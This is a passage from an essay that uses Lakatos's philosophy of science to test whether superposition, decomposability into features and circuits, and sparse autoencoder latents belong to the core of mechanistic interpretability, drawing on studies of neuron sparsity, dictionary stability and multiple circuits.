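The most detailed reply concerns size. Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in one model. A group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They held the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons a model must keep for each token. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other families without experts show the same trend:

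| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when its shared expert, which processes every token, is counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but did not prune the shared expert. Once inneratom-ai included it, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, or 12% with a more efficient way of choosing them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, because a neuron that receives only similar tokens will look specialised. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method had nearly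 the same effect. The group had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

With numbers this large, explaining a whole prediction neuron by neuron is impractical, since nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for each token. The numbers are much weaker evidence about superposition, because a network can use many neurons at once even when each neuron has only one function.

Other critics asked which texts the evidence covers. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people want interpretability mainly for unusual situations, in which a model does something nobody expected. The writer would like the neuron descriptions tested on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. An average rise of 2.9% in loss could be spread thinly over all text or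 concentrated in rare cases like these. The toy model gives a reason to worry about the second possibility, because superposition should affect rare features most.

The news report on Cammarata's essay adds two harsher judgements. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the study of onion representations, dismissed the essay as hardly more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone can know what nearly every component responds to without knowing how the components work together.

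None of these critics defends superposition itself. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic, appeared two months before the essay and assumes the established view, that models use superposition and that each neuron contributes to several features depending on context. It studies a further problem, interference between weights, and offers no new evidence for superposition. A direct defence would have to produce a circuit in a trained network that stores a feature across unrelated neurons and then reads it back, which Cammarata says is missing.

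### Readable neurons alongside superposition

Much of this dispute treats "neurons are readable" and "there is no superposition" as the same claim. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against a closely related confusion, equating polysemanticity with superposition. For example, suppose two neurons represent two perpendicular features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron.

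Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons to read. Elhage and colleagues said in 2022 that it may arise in word vectors, whose individual coordinates have no special meaning, and the same is true of the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, builds a position on this difference. (MLP layers are the ones that contain the neurons.) Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a transformer that is near full capacity, but not among its neurons, for four reasons:

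- Superposition everywhere would produce too much noise.
- The residual stream has much more need for compression.
- Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it gained.
- A parameter-decomposition method from Goodfire, called VPD, finds fewer active parts in MLP layers than there are neurons.

Of the four reasons, only the last is a direct measurement, and it is no more reliable than the method behind it. Counting neurons supports the second. The small GPT-2 described earlier has 36,864 neurons, and each adds its own vector to a stream of 768 numbers. If even a tenth of those neurons represented distinct features, the stream would have to carry almost five times as many features as it has dimensions. So the more readable the neurons turn out to be, the stronger the case for superposition in the residual stream. This does not prove superposition, because the neurons' outputs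 could be different mixtures of 768 or fewer basic features, as "queen" might be a mixture of "female" and "royal".

The 2026 evidence therefore counts against the specific claim that superposition is why neurons look polysemantic. Two of the best-known examples have plausible explanations without it, and polysemanticity is much less common in newer models than researchers had believed. Findings about Qwen can't overturn the toy model's result that a network can store more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse.

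### Applying the membership tests

On the blame test, superposition looks unprotected. Elhage and colleagues wrote that if networks could not represent more features than they have neurons, one could "comfortably" dismiss the hypothesis, and then tested whether networks could. Many later researchers, including Turner and colleagues, assumed superposition without testing it, but that is not the same as defending it against bad results. When bad results appeared in 2026, Linsefors confined superposition to the part of the network where the need for it is greatest, rather than blaming the measurements. That change is not ad hoc₁, since it rules out superposition among neurons, and it does not look ad hoc₃ either, because the 2022 paper had already separated the two settings.

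Superposition has guided more research than almost any other claim in the field. Researchers who accept it respond to a polysemantic neuron by looking for directions shared across neurons, and they expect to find more directions than neurons. Most researchers followed this plan for several years. When the existing theory failed to account for an observation, they kept the theory by supposing that the system contained more than anyone had seen. Le Verrier did the same when he proposed unseen planets to explain irregularities in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. Astronomers found the first planet, Neptune, but the second, Vulcan, turned out not to exist. The supposition behind superposition may yet prove right for the residual stream, but it has begun to look wrong for neurons.

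The removal test is the most decisive because the people who dropped the claim still explain networks by taking them apart, and so are clearly still in the programme. Cammarata helped write the 2020 essay and find the circuit that introduced superposition. Cammarata has since rejected superposition, but still studies features and circuits, builds on the 2020 results, and thinks the outlook for interpretability is "far better" than before. Tigges and colleagues trace how neurons drive one another, much as Olah's team did with the car detector. Linsefors keeps superposition for the residual stream but doubts that the concept has much practical use, and draws on a method that decomposes weights.

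Researchers who return to neurons can still belong to the same programme, even though they reject the instrument that dominated the field after 2022. The founders' claims of 2020 do not include superposition, and these researchers keep the two claims on which Olah and colleagues said the work depended. The field also never hoped that superposition was true. Elhage and colleagues begin their paper by saying how convenient it would be if every neuron matched a clean feature, and they introduce superposition to explain why that so often fails. Giving up superposition would therefore make the field's work easier, whereas giving up gravitation would not have helped Newtonians.

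By these tests, superposition belongs to the positive heuristic, and the specific claim that it causes polysemantic neurons belongs to the protective belt. The fullest proposed hard core, which combined linear representation, superposition and decomposability, therefore includes more than researchers have been willing to protect.

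## Testing the third candidate: decomposability into features and circuits

Linear representation and superposition are outside the hard core, so decomposability is the only part of the fullest proposal left to test. In its weak form, some of a network's behaviours have parts that people can understand, and the curve and car detectors in InceptionV1 are enough to establish this. In its strong form, the whole network splits into such parts, the parts together explain everything it does, and only one way of splitting it is correct.

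The field's larger ambitions depend on the strong form. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote a 2022 hope that researchers might "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and Olah's suggestion a year later that they might then check that a model will never lie. A partial list of features isn't enough for this check, because the model may lie using something missing from the list. Two complete but different lists would also be a problem if only one contained a feature for deception.

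### Definitions of a feature

Whether networks consist of features depends on what a feature is, and researchers have used at least five definitions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for instance, call features the relevant variables in a model's computation, and compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to infer from what they could observe. Each definition settles part of the question in advance:

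| A feature is… | True by definition | Still to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| a property that people can put into words | People can understand features | The network uses them |
| a direction in activation space | Every network has features, all of them linear | Any of them means anything |
| whatever a large enough network would give its own neuron | Some larger network has a neuron for each feature | The smaller network contains them too |
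| a latent of a sparse autoencoder | Sparse autoencoders find features | The network uses them, and another training run would find the same ones |
| a variable in the network's computation | Features help to produce the output | People can understand them |

A writer who switches between the first and last definitions mid-argument can seem to have shown both that people understand the features and that the network computes with them.

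Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt a stricter test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. On this test, a pattern of activations represents "French" only if it meets three conditions. The pattern must carry information about whether the text is French. Removing that information must make the model do worse at its task. Copying the pattern into the activations for an English text must make the model more likely to treat the text as French. A proposed feature can fail any of these conditions, so claims about single features are testable. The test doesn't measure how much of a network's activity consists of patterns that would pass.

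### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith questioned whether features make up everything in a network. Paulo and Belrose cite the essay for the point that the hopes of 2022 and 2023 presupposed a single objective decomposition, which nobody had established.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives an example, credited partly to Smith, of why a network might not have a single correct set of features. Suppose a network processes circles, squares and triangles, each coloured red, green or blue. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, uses two entries to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, uses only one. Both describe every input perfectly, and the larger dictionary is sparser. To choose between them,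 a researcher has to look at how the network uses the information, for example by checking whether a change to "blue" has the same effect on squares as on circles.

Even a complete list of features could also leave something out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was an accurate description of how the program played, but its code contained no such rule. The habit came from the interaction of many other rules. If a language model's tendency to deceive arose in the same way, no feature on the list would be labelled "deception".

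A defender of decomposability can accept the chess example, because the rules in the code are parts, and anyone who follows how they interact can explain the habit. Dennett's case therefore counts against every behaviour having its own feature. Features and circuits together could still explain every behaviour, though the explanation may be very long.

### The argument that networks contain explanations

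Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most developed argument for the other side. On their view, a network that does well on unseen data must have picked up regularities in the world. The structures that hold those regularities amount to an implicit explanation of what the network does, which they call the *ur-explanation*. They count an interpretability researcher's account as faithful if it matches the network's activations at every layer, not just its final output.

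Their argument adapts one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made about science. Scientific theories make very accurate new predictions. This success would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so they are probably close to it, and the things they describe probably exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this reasoning to networks, arguing that a network that predicts new data well probably contains representations of real things. They then apply it to explanations of networks, arguing that an explanation that predicts the activations layer by layer is probably close to the ur-explanation. They conclude that researchers should be realists about features and that the ur-explanation is unique.

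The first step is plausible, but it doesn't establish decomposability, because a network's success suggests only that something inside it tracks the world, not that this something has separable parts. The step to uniqueness is even weaker, since Newton's theory was very successful for two centuries before Einstein replaced its account of what gravity is.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that every network has a trivial explanation, the complete record of its calculation on a given input. That record matches every activation exactly, so a close fit isn't enough to make an explanation good. They also want explanations to be short and illuminating, and they accept that the best one depends on the concepts and purposes of the person asking. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". These views are consistent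 if there is one set of facts about the network and many good descriptions of it. But then a researcher's list of parts is one description among several, and the uniqueness of the underlying facts does little to support it.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Leask and colleagues made the strong form testable. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't split into smaller ones). They compared eight sparse autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

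One test of completeness is to insert latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then reconstructs the network's activations better, the new latent carries information that was missing. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, which is now included twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Inserting latents of this kind, such as one that responds to the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the smallest dictionary's reconstruction.

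"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests atomicity by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, approximating each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The components of the Albert Einstein direction included directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a direction's components, a language model picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the large dictionary isn't simply a list of their combinations.

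The result on completeness is unsurprising, as few people would expect 768 latents to cover everything GPT-2 represents. The result on atomicity is more damaging, but Leask and colleagues trace it to the training of sparse autoencoders, which rewards using one latent for "Einstein" over several simpler ones. That is a fault in the tool, and a better one might not have it. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

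Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders with the same dictionary size on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same text in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They paired the 32,768 latents of one autoencoder with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, and counted a latent as shared if the direction it read from the network and the direction it wrote back were each within about 46 degrees of its partner's. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary four times as large, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

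The latents without a counterpart were not all rubbish. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal text, and its description predicted its activity well, while its nominal partner in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short joining words. A researcher with only one of the two dictionaries would have no way of knowing what was missing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, and not a list of the features the model truly uses. (An older type of sparse autoencoder agreed with itself more often.)

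Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent in one reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it. Most reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Switching off many unstable latents harmed the model's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

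The unstable directions also lay in nearly the same subspace in every run, so two runs can produce different axes for the same plane. This makes the instability less of a problem for anyone who wants to know roughly what a network represents. But it doesn't support the strong form, which held that the individual units were the parts.

Researchers also cannot identify the right units by checking how well a dictionary reconstructs the activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents closely matched latents in that autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

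### A prediction of stable features

The best defence of unique parts is mathematical. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of a few directions from one large, well-behaved dictionary, and that the network's inputs cover a rich range of combinations. They prove that this dictionary is then essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once.

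They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins a single word for the pair, "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree alone, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", where "tree" would have been enough. So there is pressure to use the simpler words, whatever vocabulary one starts with.

Peng and colleagues reasoned that if atomic features exist, a small dictionary should find the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep them. These predictions went against the common opinion of sparse autoencoders. They tested them on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of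 their directions. The typical figure for principal component analysis, an older method, was 1%.

They also predicted that a broad feature that disappears as the dictionary grows would return as the dictionary grew further. They found cases of this, including a latent for the prefix "a". But the disappearance did not occur when they let the smaller dictionaries use more latents at once, so it may reflect a poor choice of settings.

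This is close to what Lakatos asked of a progressive change. The researchers derived risky predictions from a stated assumption, and several held on data that nobody had used to form that assumption. Their treatment of latents that don't persist is the weak point. They call these "molecules", mixtures of atoms that a larger dictionary would separate, but a defender could say this of any latent that failed to reappear. The idea is not ad hoc₁, because it implies that closely related latents should point in less similar directions as dictionaries grow. For prefixes, the typical cosine similarity fell from 0.144 to 0.008 between dictionaries of about 32,000 and 131,000 latents. Nobody has yet tested the theory on the residual streams of language models, where most of the trouble with unstable latents arose.

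Paulo and Belrose's findings are easier to reconcile with those of Peng and colleagues than they seem. In both, the latents that reappear tend to be the most frequently active ones, and larger dictionaries add many rare ones. Researchers can therefore have some confidence in the common parts of a network but much less in the rare parts, which might well include a feature for deception.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

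Circuits have the same problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

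Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count anything above 0 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on". Each reading also has to fit the later neurons, which rules out many combinations. Even so, the average circuit had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of over 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

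The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Since a language model must perform an enormous number of tasks, it may leave far less room for competing explanations than a network that computes XOR. The test for a circuit was also lenient, because a circuit could pass by performing the task alone, even if the full network did not rely on it. The experiment therefore shows most clearly that the field's criteria are too loose to select one explanation.

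Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but work interchangeably. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a model can have several circuits with little overlap that are all faithful to the same behaviour. Because a large model has so many possible circuits, the proof shows by counting that some very different ones must produce almost the same result. When the model clearly favours one answer, these small differences don't change it.

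Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how often this happens. Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", the intermediate step in working out the answer. In three smaller models, Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each of about ten similar questions, overwrote them with the values they had on a question whose answer was the intermediate step, and tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group shifted the model's preference to the intermediate answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause the shift alone. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

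The explanations in such cases can all be correct. If either of two levers stops a train, a full description of the train mentions both. Redundancy counts against a claim to have found *the* circuit for a behaviour, but it is compatible with decomposability. The XOR network is a more serious problem because its explanations assign conflicting computations to the same neuron.

Yavuz also found 12 neurons that only looked like an explanation of how a model answers questions about the capitals of countries. Setting them to zero made the model 27% less decided about its answers, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced their values with those from questions about other capitals, nothing changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

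The size of the parts matters too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of large components (MLP blocks and attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer) were consistent within a task but not specific to it, because removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much. Circuits made of neurons were more specific but much less consistent. Part of the trouble may be that what people regard as one behaviour is several in the network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 136 pairs of variants of the same task, in which a circuit found on one variant often failed on the other.

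### Universality across models

If different models developed the same features, that would suggest that the features belong to the models and not to the method for finding them. Peng and colleagues compared the features of the two embedding models. Of roughly 131,000 latents in each dictionary, about 11,000 (8%) had a counterpart in the other with strongly correlated activity, and about 27,000 (21%) had one under a looser standard. Some of the shared features are very specific, such as those for trade tariffs and half-angle identities in trigonometry.

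It is hard to say whether 8% is a lot. Most latents can differ even between two dictionaries for the *same* model, so a missing match may be due to the dictionaries rather than a difference between the models. Peng and colleagues also trained both dictionaries on the same texts, which may have increased the number of matches.

A network could decompose into features and circuits that no other network shares, so decomposability doesn't depend on universality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate the claim that all large networks learn the same concepts from the claim that people could learn whatever concepts a network has, and interpretability needs only the second. The founders were therefore right in 2020 to treat universality as dispensable.

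### A claim about networks or a rule of method

Uniqueness is testable, and most of the evidence is against it for the units and criteria now in use. Without uniqueness, the strong form weakens to a middle form, the claim that for every important behaviour of a trained network, there are parts that people can understand and that together explain it.

No single experiment can refute the middle form, for the same reason that none can refute "every event has a cause". Someone who finds no cause may have searched in the wrong place. The middle form also risks being trivially true, because the full record of a calculation explains every output in terms of the calculation's parts. Only the word "understandable" excludes that record, so what the claim means depends on how short an explanation must be to count as understandable.

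Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. That seems too weak a requirement. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number of parameters rises 100-fold, while the number of neurons needed per token rises about 20-fold in inneratom-ai's measurements. If we treat neurons as a rough stand-in for length, the largest model meets the requirement even though its explanation would be far too long to read.

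Lakatos would not object to a core that no single experiment can refute, since Newton's laws formed one. But if decomposability were such a core, researchers could no longer cite a successful explanation as evidence for it, because a failed one would not have counted against it. They would also lose the safety argument, because a rule to keep looking for parts gives them no grounds to say that they have found all of them.

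A long run of failures could still count against the middle form. Suppose researchers keep changing the unit, and each new unit works on a few showcase examples, but the share of ordinary behaviour they can predict from the parts never rises, and different methods don't come to agree as researchers add data. The programme would then be degenerating, even though researchers could excuse each failure. It would be in serious trouble if someone then predicted what networks do without taking them apart, perhaps from general laws about training. The record so far is mixed. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement between dictionaries improves with more data, but Paulo and Belrose found that it falls as the dictionaries get larger.

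### Membership of the core

The middle form passes the blame test easily. Researchers began with neurons and attention heads, and when many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, they blamed the choice of unit and moved to the latents of sparse autoencoders. When the latents proved unstable, Leask and colleagues suggested looking for other methods or choosing a dictionary to suit the task. Some researchers have since returned to neurons, and others have decomposed the weights instead. None of these groups concluded from a unit's failure that networks have no understandable parts.

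Uniqueness fails the removal test because researchers have given it up and continued to work in the programme. Paulo and Belrose dropped it and still recommend sparse autoencoders as a tool. Sharkey and Nanda, who were part of the team that doubted canonical units, have worked on interpretability throughout. The middle form is harder to test this way. Doerig and colleagues deny that simple, interpretable equations can replace a network, but they work in a neighbouring programme, so their denial did not involve leaving this one. The test also risks being circular, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability partly by its step-by-step causal explanations, and by that definition someone who stopped looking for mechanisms would no longer be doing it.

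The middle form gives researchers only a little guidance. Someone who believes it will respond to a failed explanation by looking for different parts and testing them by intervening on the network, but will need other ideas to decide which parts to try. A positive heuristic should supply those ideas, and most of them have come from linear representation and superposition.

The middle form is therefore the best candidate for the hard core, but the obvious objection is that it is too general to be one. Physiologists and watch repairers also explain wholes by their parts. Schwann's theory made the more specific claim that living things consist of cells. Interpretability researchers started with two comparably specific claims, that networks consist of features and that features are directions. They have since relaxed both, and now protect only something like the general claim that networks have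 understandable parts of some kind.

The core does rule out the view that one can only run a network and see what happens. It requires the trained network to contain parts, in its weights and activations, that have predictable effects when someone changes them. But these are mostly restrictions on what researchers will accept as an explanation, so the core is closer to a rule of method than to a theory of networks, much like the core that Doerig and colleagues state for their own field.

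A thin core also makes Zahar's rule too easy to satisfy. Hardly anyone proposed that networks have understandable parts in order to explain a particular result, so almost every success would count as novel. A fair judge has to ask what the unit proposed at each stage led researchers to predict that the previous unit did not.

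## Judging the first shift: from neurons to sparse autoencoders

In 2023, researchers began to replace neurons with the latents of sparse autoencoders as their unit of analysis. Many neurons respond to several things, and researchers hoped that each latent would respond to only one. The method produced some of the field's best-known results, but it also had faults that researchers are still trying to repair. The original move and the repairs need to be judged separately, because the evidence for one has little bearing on the other.

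### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its own input. A sparse autoencoder copies activation vectors, which researchers collect by running a language model on a large amount of text and recording one layer. For each vector x, the *encoder* calculates how active every latent is:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction along which latent i reads the vector, and bᵢ is a constant that can turn weak readings into zeros. The *decoder* then builds the copy:

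x′ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Each dᵢ is the direction that latent i adds to the copy, and c is a constant vector. The directions d₁ to dₘ form the dictionary, which can have many more entries than x has numbers.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make this quantity small:

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, and researchers set its weight, λ. When the dictionary has more directions than the vector has dimensions, many combinations of latents can build the same vector, and the penalty is lowest for those that use few latents at low strengths. If the dictionary contains the directions f and g from the earlier example, two active latents can copy a = 5f + 2g exactly, with a penalty of 7λ.

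In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) fixed the length of every direction at one. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling each direction and halving each activation.

Nobody labels the data or specifies which concepts to look for. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common.

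### The plan of 2022

Researchers at Anthropic had described this move before anyone made it work. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) listed three ways to find features that superposition hides: training models without superposition, using *dictionary learning* to find the overlapping directions in an ordinary model, or combining the two.

Dictionary learning finds a set of directions such that each vector in a collection can be built from only a few of them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it in 1997 to model the visual cortex, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied it to a transformer in 2021. In a 2022 post, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using sparse autoencoders for it. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication of their experiment on artificial data, lists several next steps, including a test of whether the directions in a real transformer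 are easier to interpret than its neurons. Cunningham and colleagues later ran that test. The shift therefore came out of the positive heuristic and is not ad hoc₃.

Another part of the plan failed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that Anthropic's team first spent a long time trying to train models without superposition, even training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Such models can't have superposition, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

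A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a text always has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and that each is followed by a different word. The model predicts that word from a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present but has to guess among three words otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features.

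This result deserved more attention than it got, because polysemantic neurons were the anomaly that superposition was supposed to explain, and Anthropic's own team had produced them without superposition. The researchers concluded only that they should turn to dictionary learning. Three years later, studies of neurons in larger models again suggested that superposition is not the main reason neurons look polysemantic.

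Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder over more powerful forms of dictionary learning partly because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model cannot access. The autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as one layer of a transformer, so the model can plausibly access any feature the encoder finds.

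### What the early papers found

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. In the blind rating that gave the median neuron a score of 0, the median for latents was 12 out of 14. (The rater was one of the team, but did not know which items were neurons.)

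One latent responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training text was Arabic, but Arabic made up 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of languages. When the researchers switched the latent off, the model predicted Arabic text less well, and when they held it at a high value, the model's output shifted towards Arabic.

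These effects on the output are the best evidence in the paper. Bricken and colleagues point out that the autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations and had no information about how the rest of the model used them. A latent could have picked out Arabic text without affecting the output. By Zahar's rule, the match between what activates a latent and how it affects the output is a novel fact.

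The team also made an unexpected discovery about base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, while the dictionary with 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third followed no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. The transformer, which has only one layer, distinguishes base64 that encodes text from other base64. The theory of superposition did not predict this, so the finding is better evidence that the autoencoder is a good instrument than that the theory behind it is correct.

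Cunningham and colleagues studied the residual streams of two Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters. They had GPT-4 describe each latent from sample texts and GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the latent's activations on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Latents scored higher than the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared by the last. The scores were modest, and those of the first five latents in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

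They then tested the latents on sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". Copying in latent values from a sentence with a different name moved the model's output towards that name. This took fewer changes than it did with principal component analysis, one of the older methods. The autoencoder had not been trained for this task, so this result also counts as novel.

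Two findings in the appendices of the same paper fit the theory less well. Dictionaries with *fewer* latents than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones. Interpretable latents are therefore not evidence that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, although many later papers treated them as such. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the weight of the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no sharp bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations. More than a year later, others showed that dictionaries trained on the same data learn different latents.

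Bricken and colleagues hoped that the method would work on much larger models and expected the remaining difficulties to be mostly engineering problems. Their forecast about larger models proved right in 2024, when Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, where they found the Golden Gate Bridge latent among many others, and a team at OpenAI applied it to GPT-4.

### What the copies leave out

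Researchers can measure what a dictionary misses by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's copies and running the rest of the model. Bricken and colleagues found that the resulting increase in loss was 21% of the increase from deleting the layer. With their largest dictionary, it was 5.5%. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in the smaller Pythia model, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is guessing among, so this is a large increase for one layer.

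These percentages make the method look better than it is, because they compare the copies with deleting a layer, which does a lot of damage. Bricken and colleagues also expected the remaining loss to come from a long tail of rare features, each of which adds little. A dictionary could therefore recover 95% of the loss and still lack most of the model's features, including the unusual ones that matter for safety.

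### Shrinkage, splitting and absorption

Some of the error comes from the sparsity penalty itself. Suppose a feature is present with strength a, and one latent with the right direction represents it with activation f. The loss is

(a − f)² + λf.

Its derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero when

f = a − λ/2.

With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 therefore gives a reading of 1.8. An accurate reading of 2 would have no reconstruction error but a penalty of 0.8, while a reading of 1.8 has an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.72, for a total of 0.76. Researchers call this underestimation *shrinkage*. Every nonzero reading is too low by 0.2, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. A feature of strength 0.4 gives a reading of 0.2, and any feature weaker than 0.2 gives a reading of zero.

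The base64 latent *split* when the dictionary grew. In one of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a network has clusters of similar features with similar directions, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad latent. On this view, a larger dictionary separates the features more finely, and nobody needs to know the correct number of latents.

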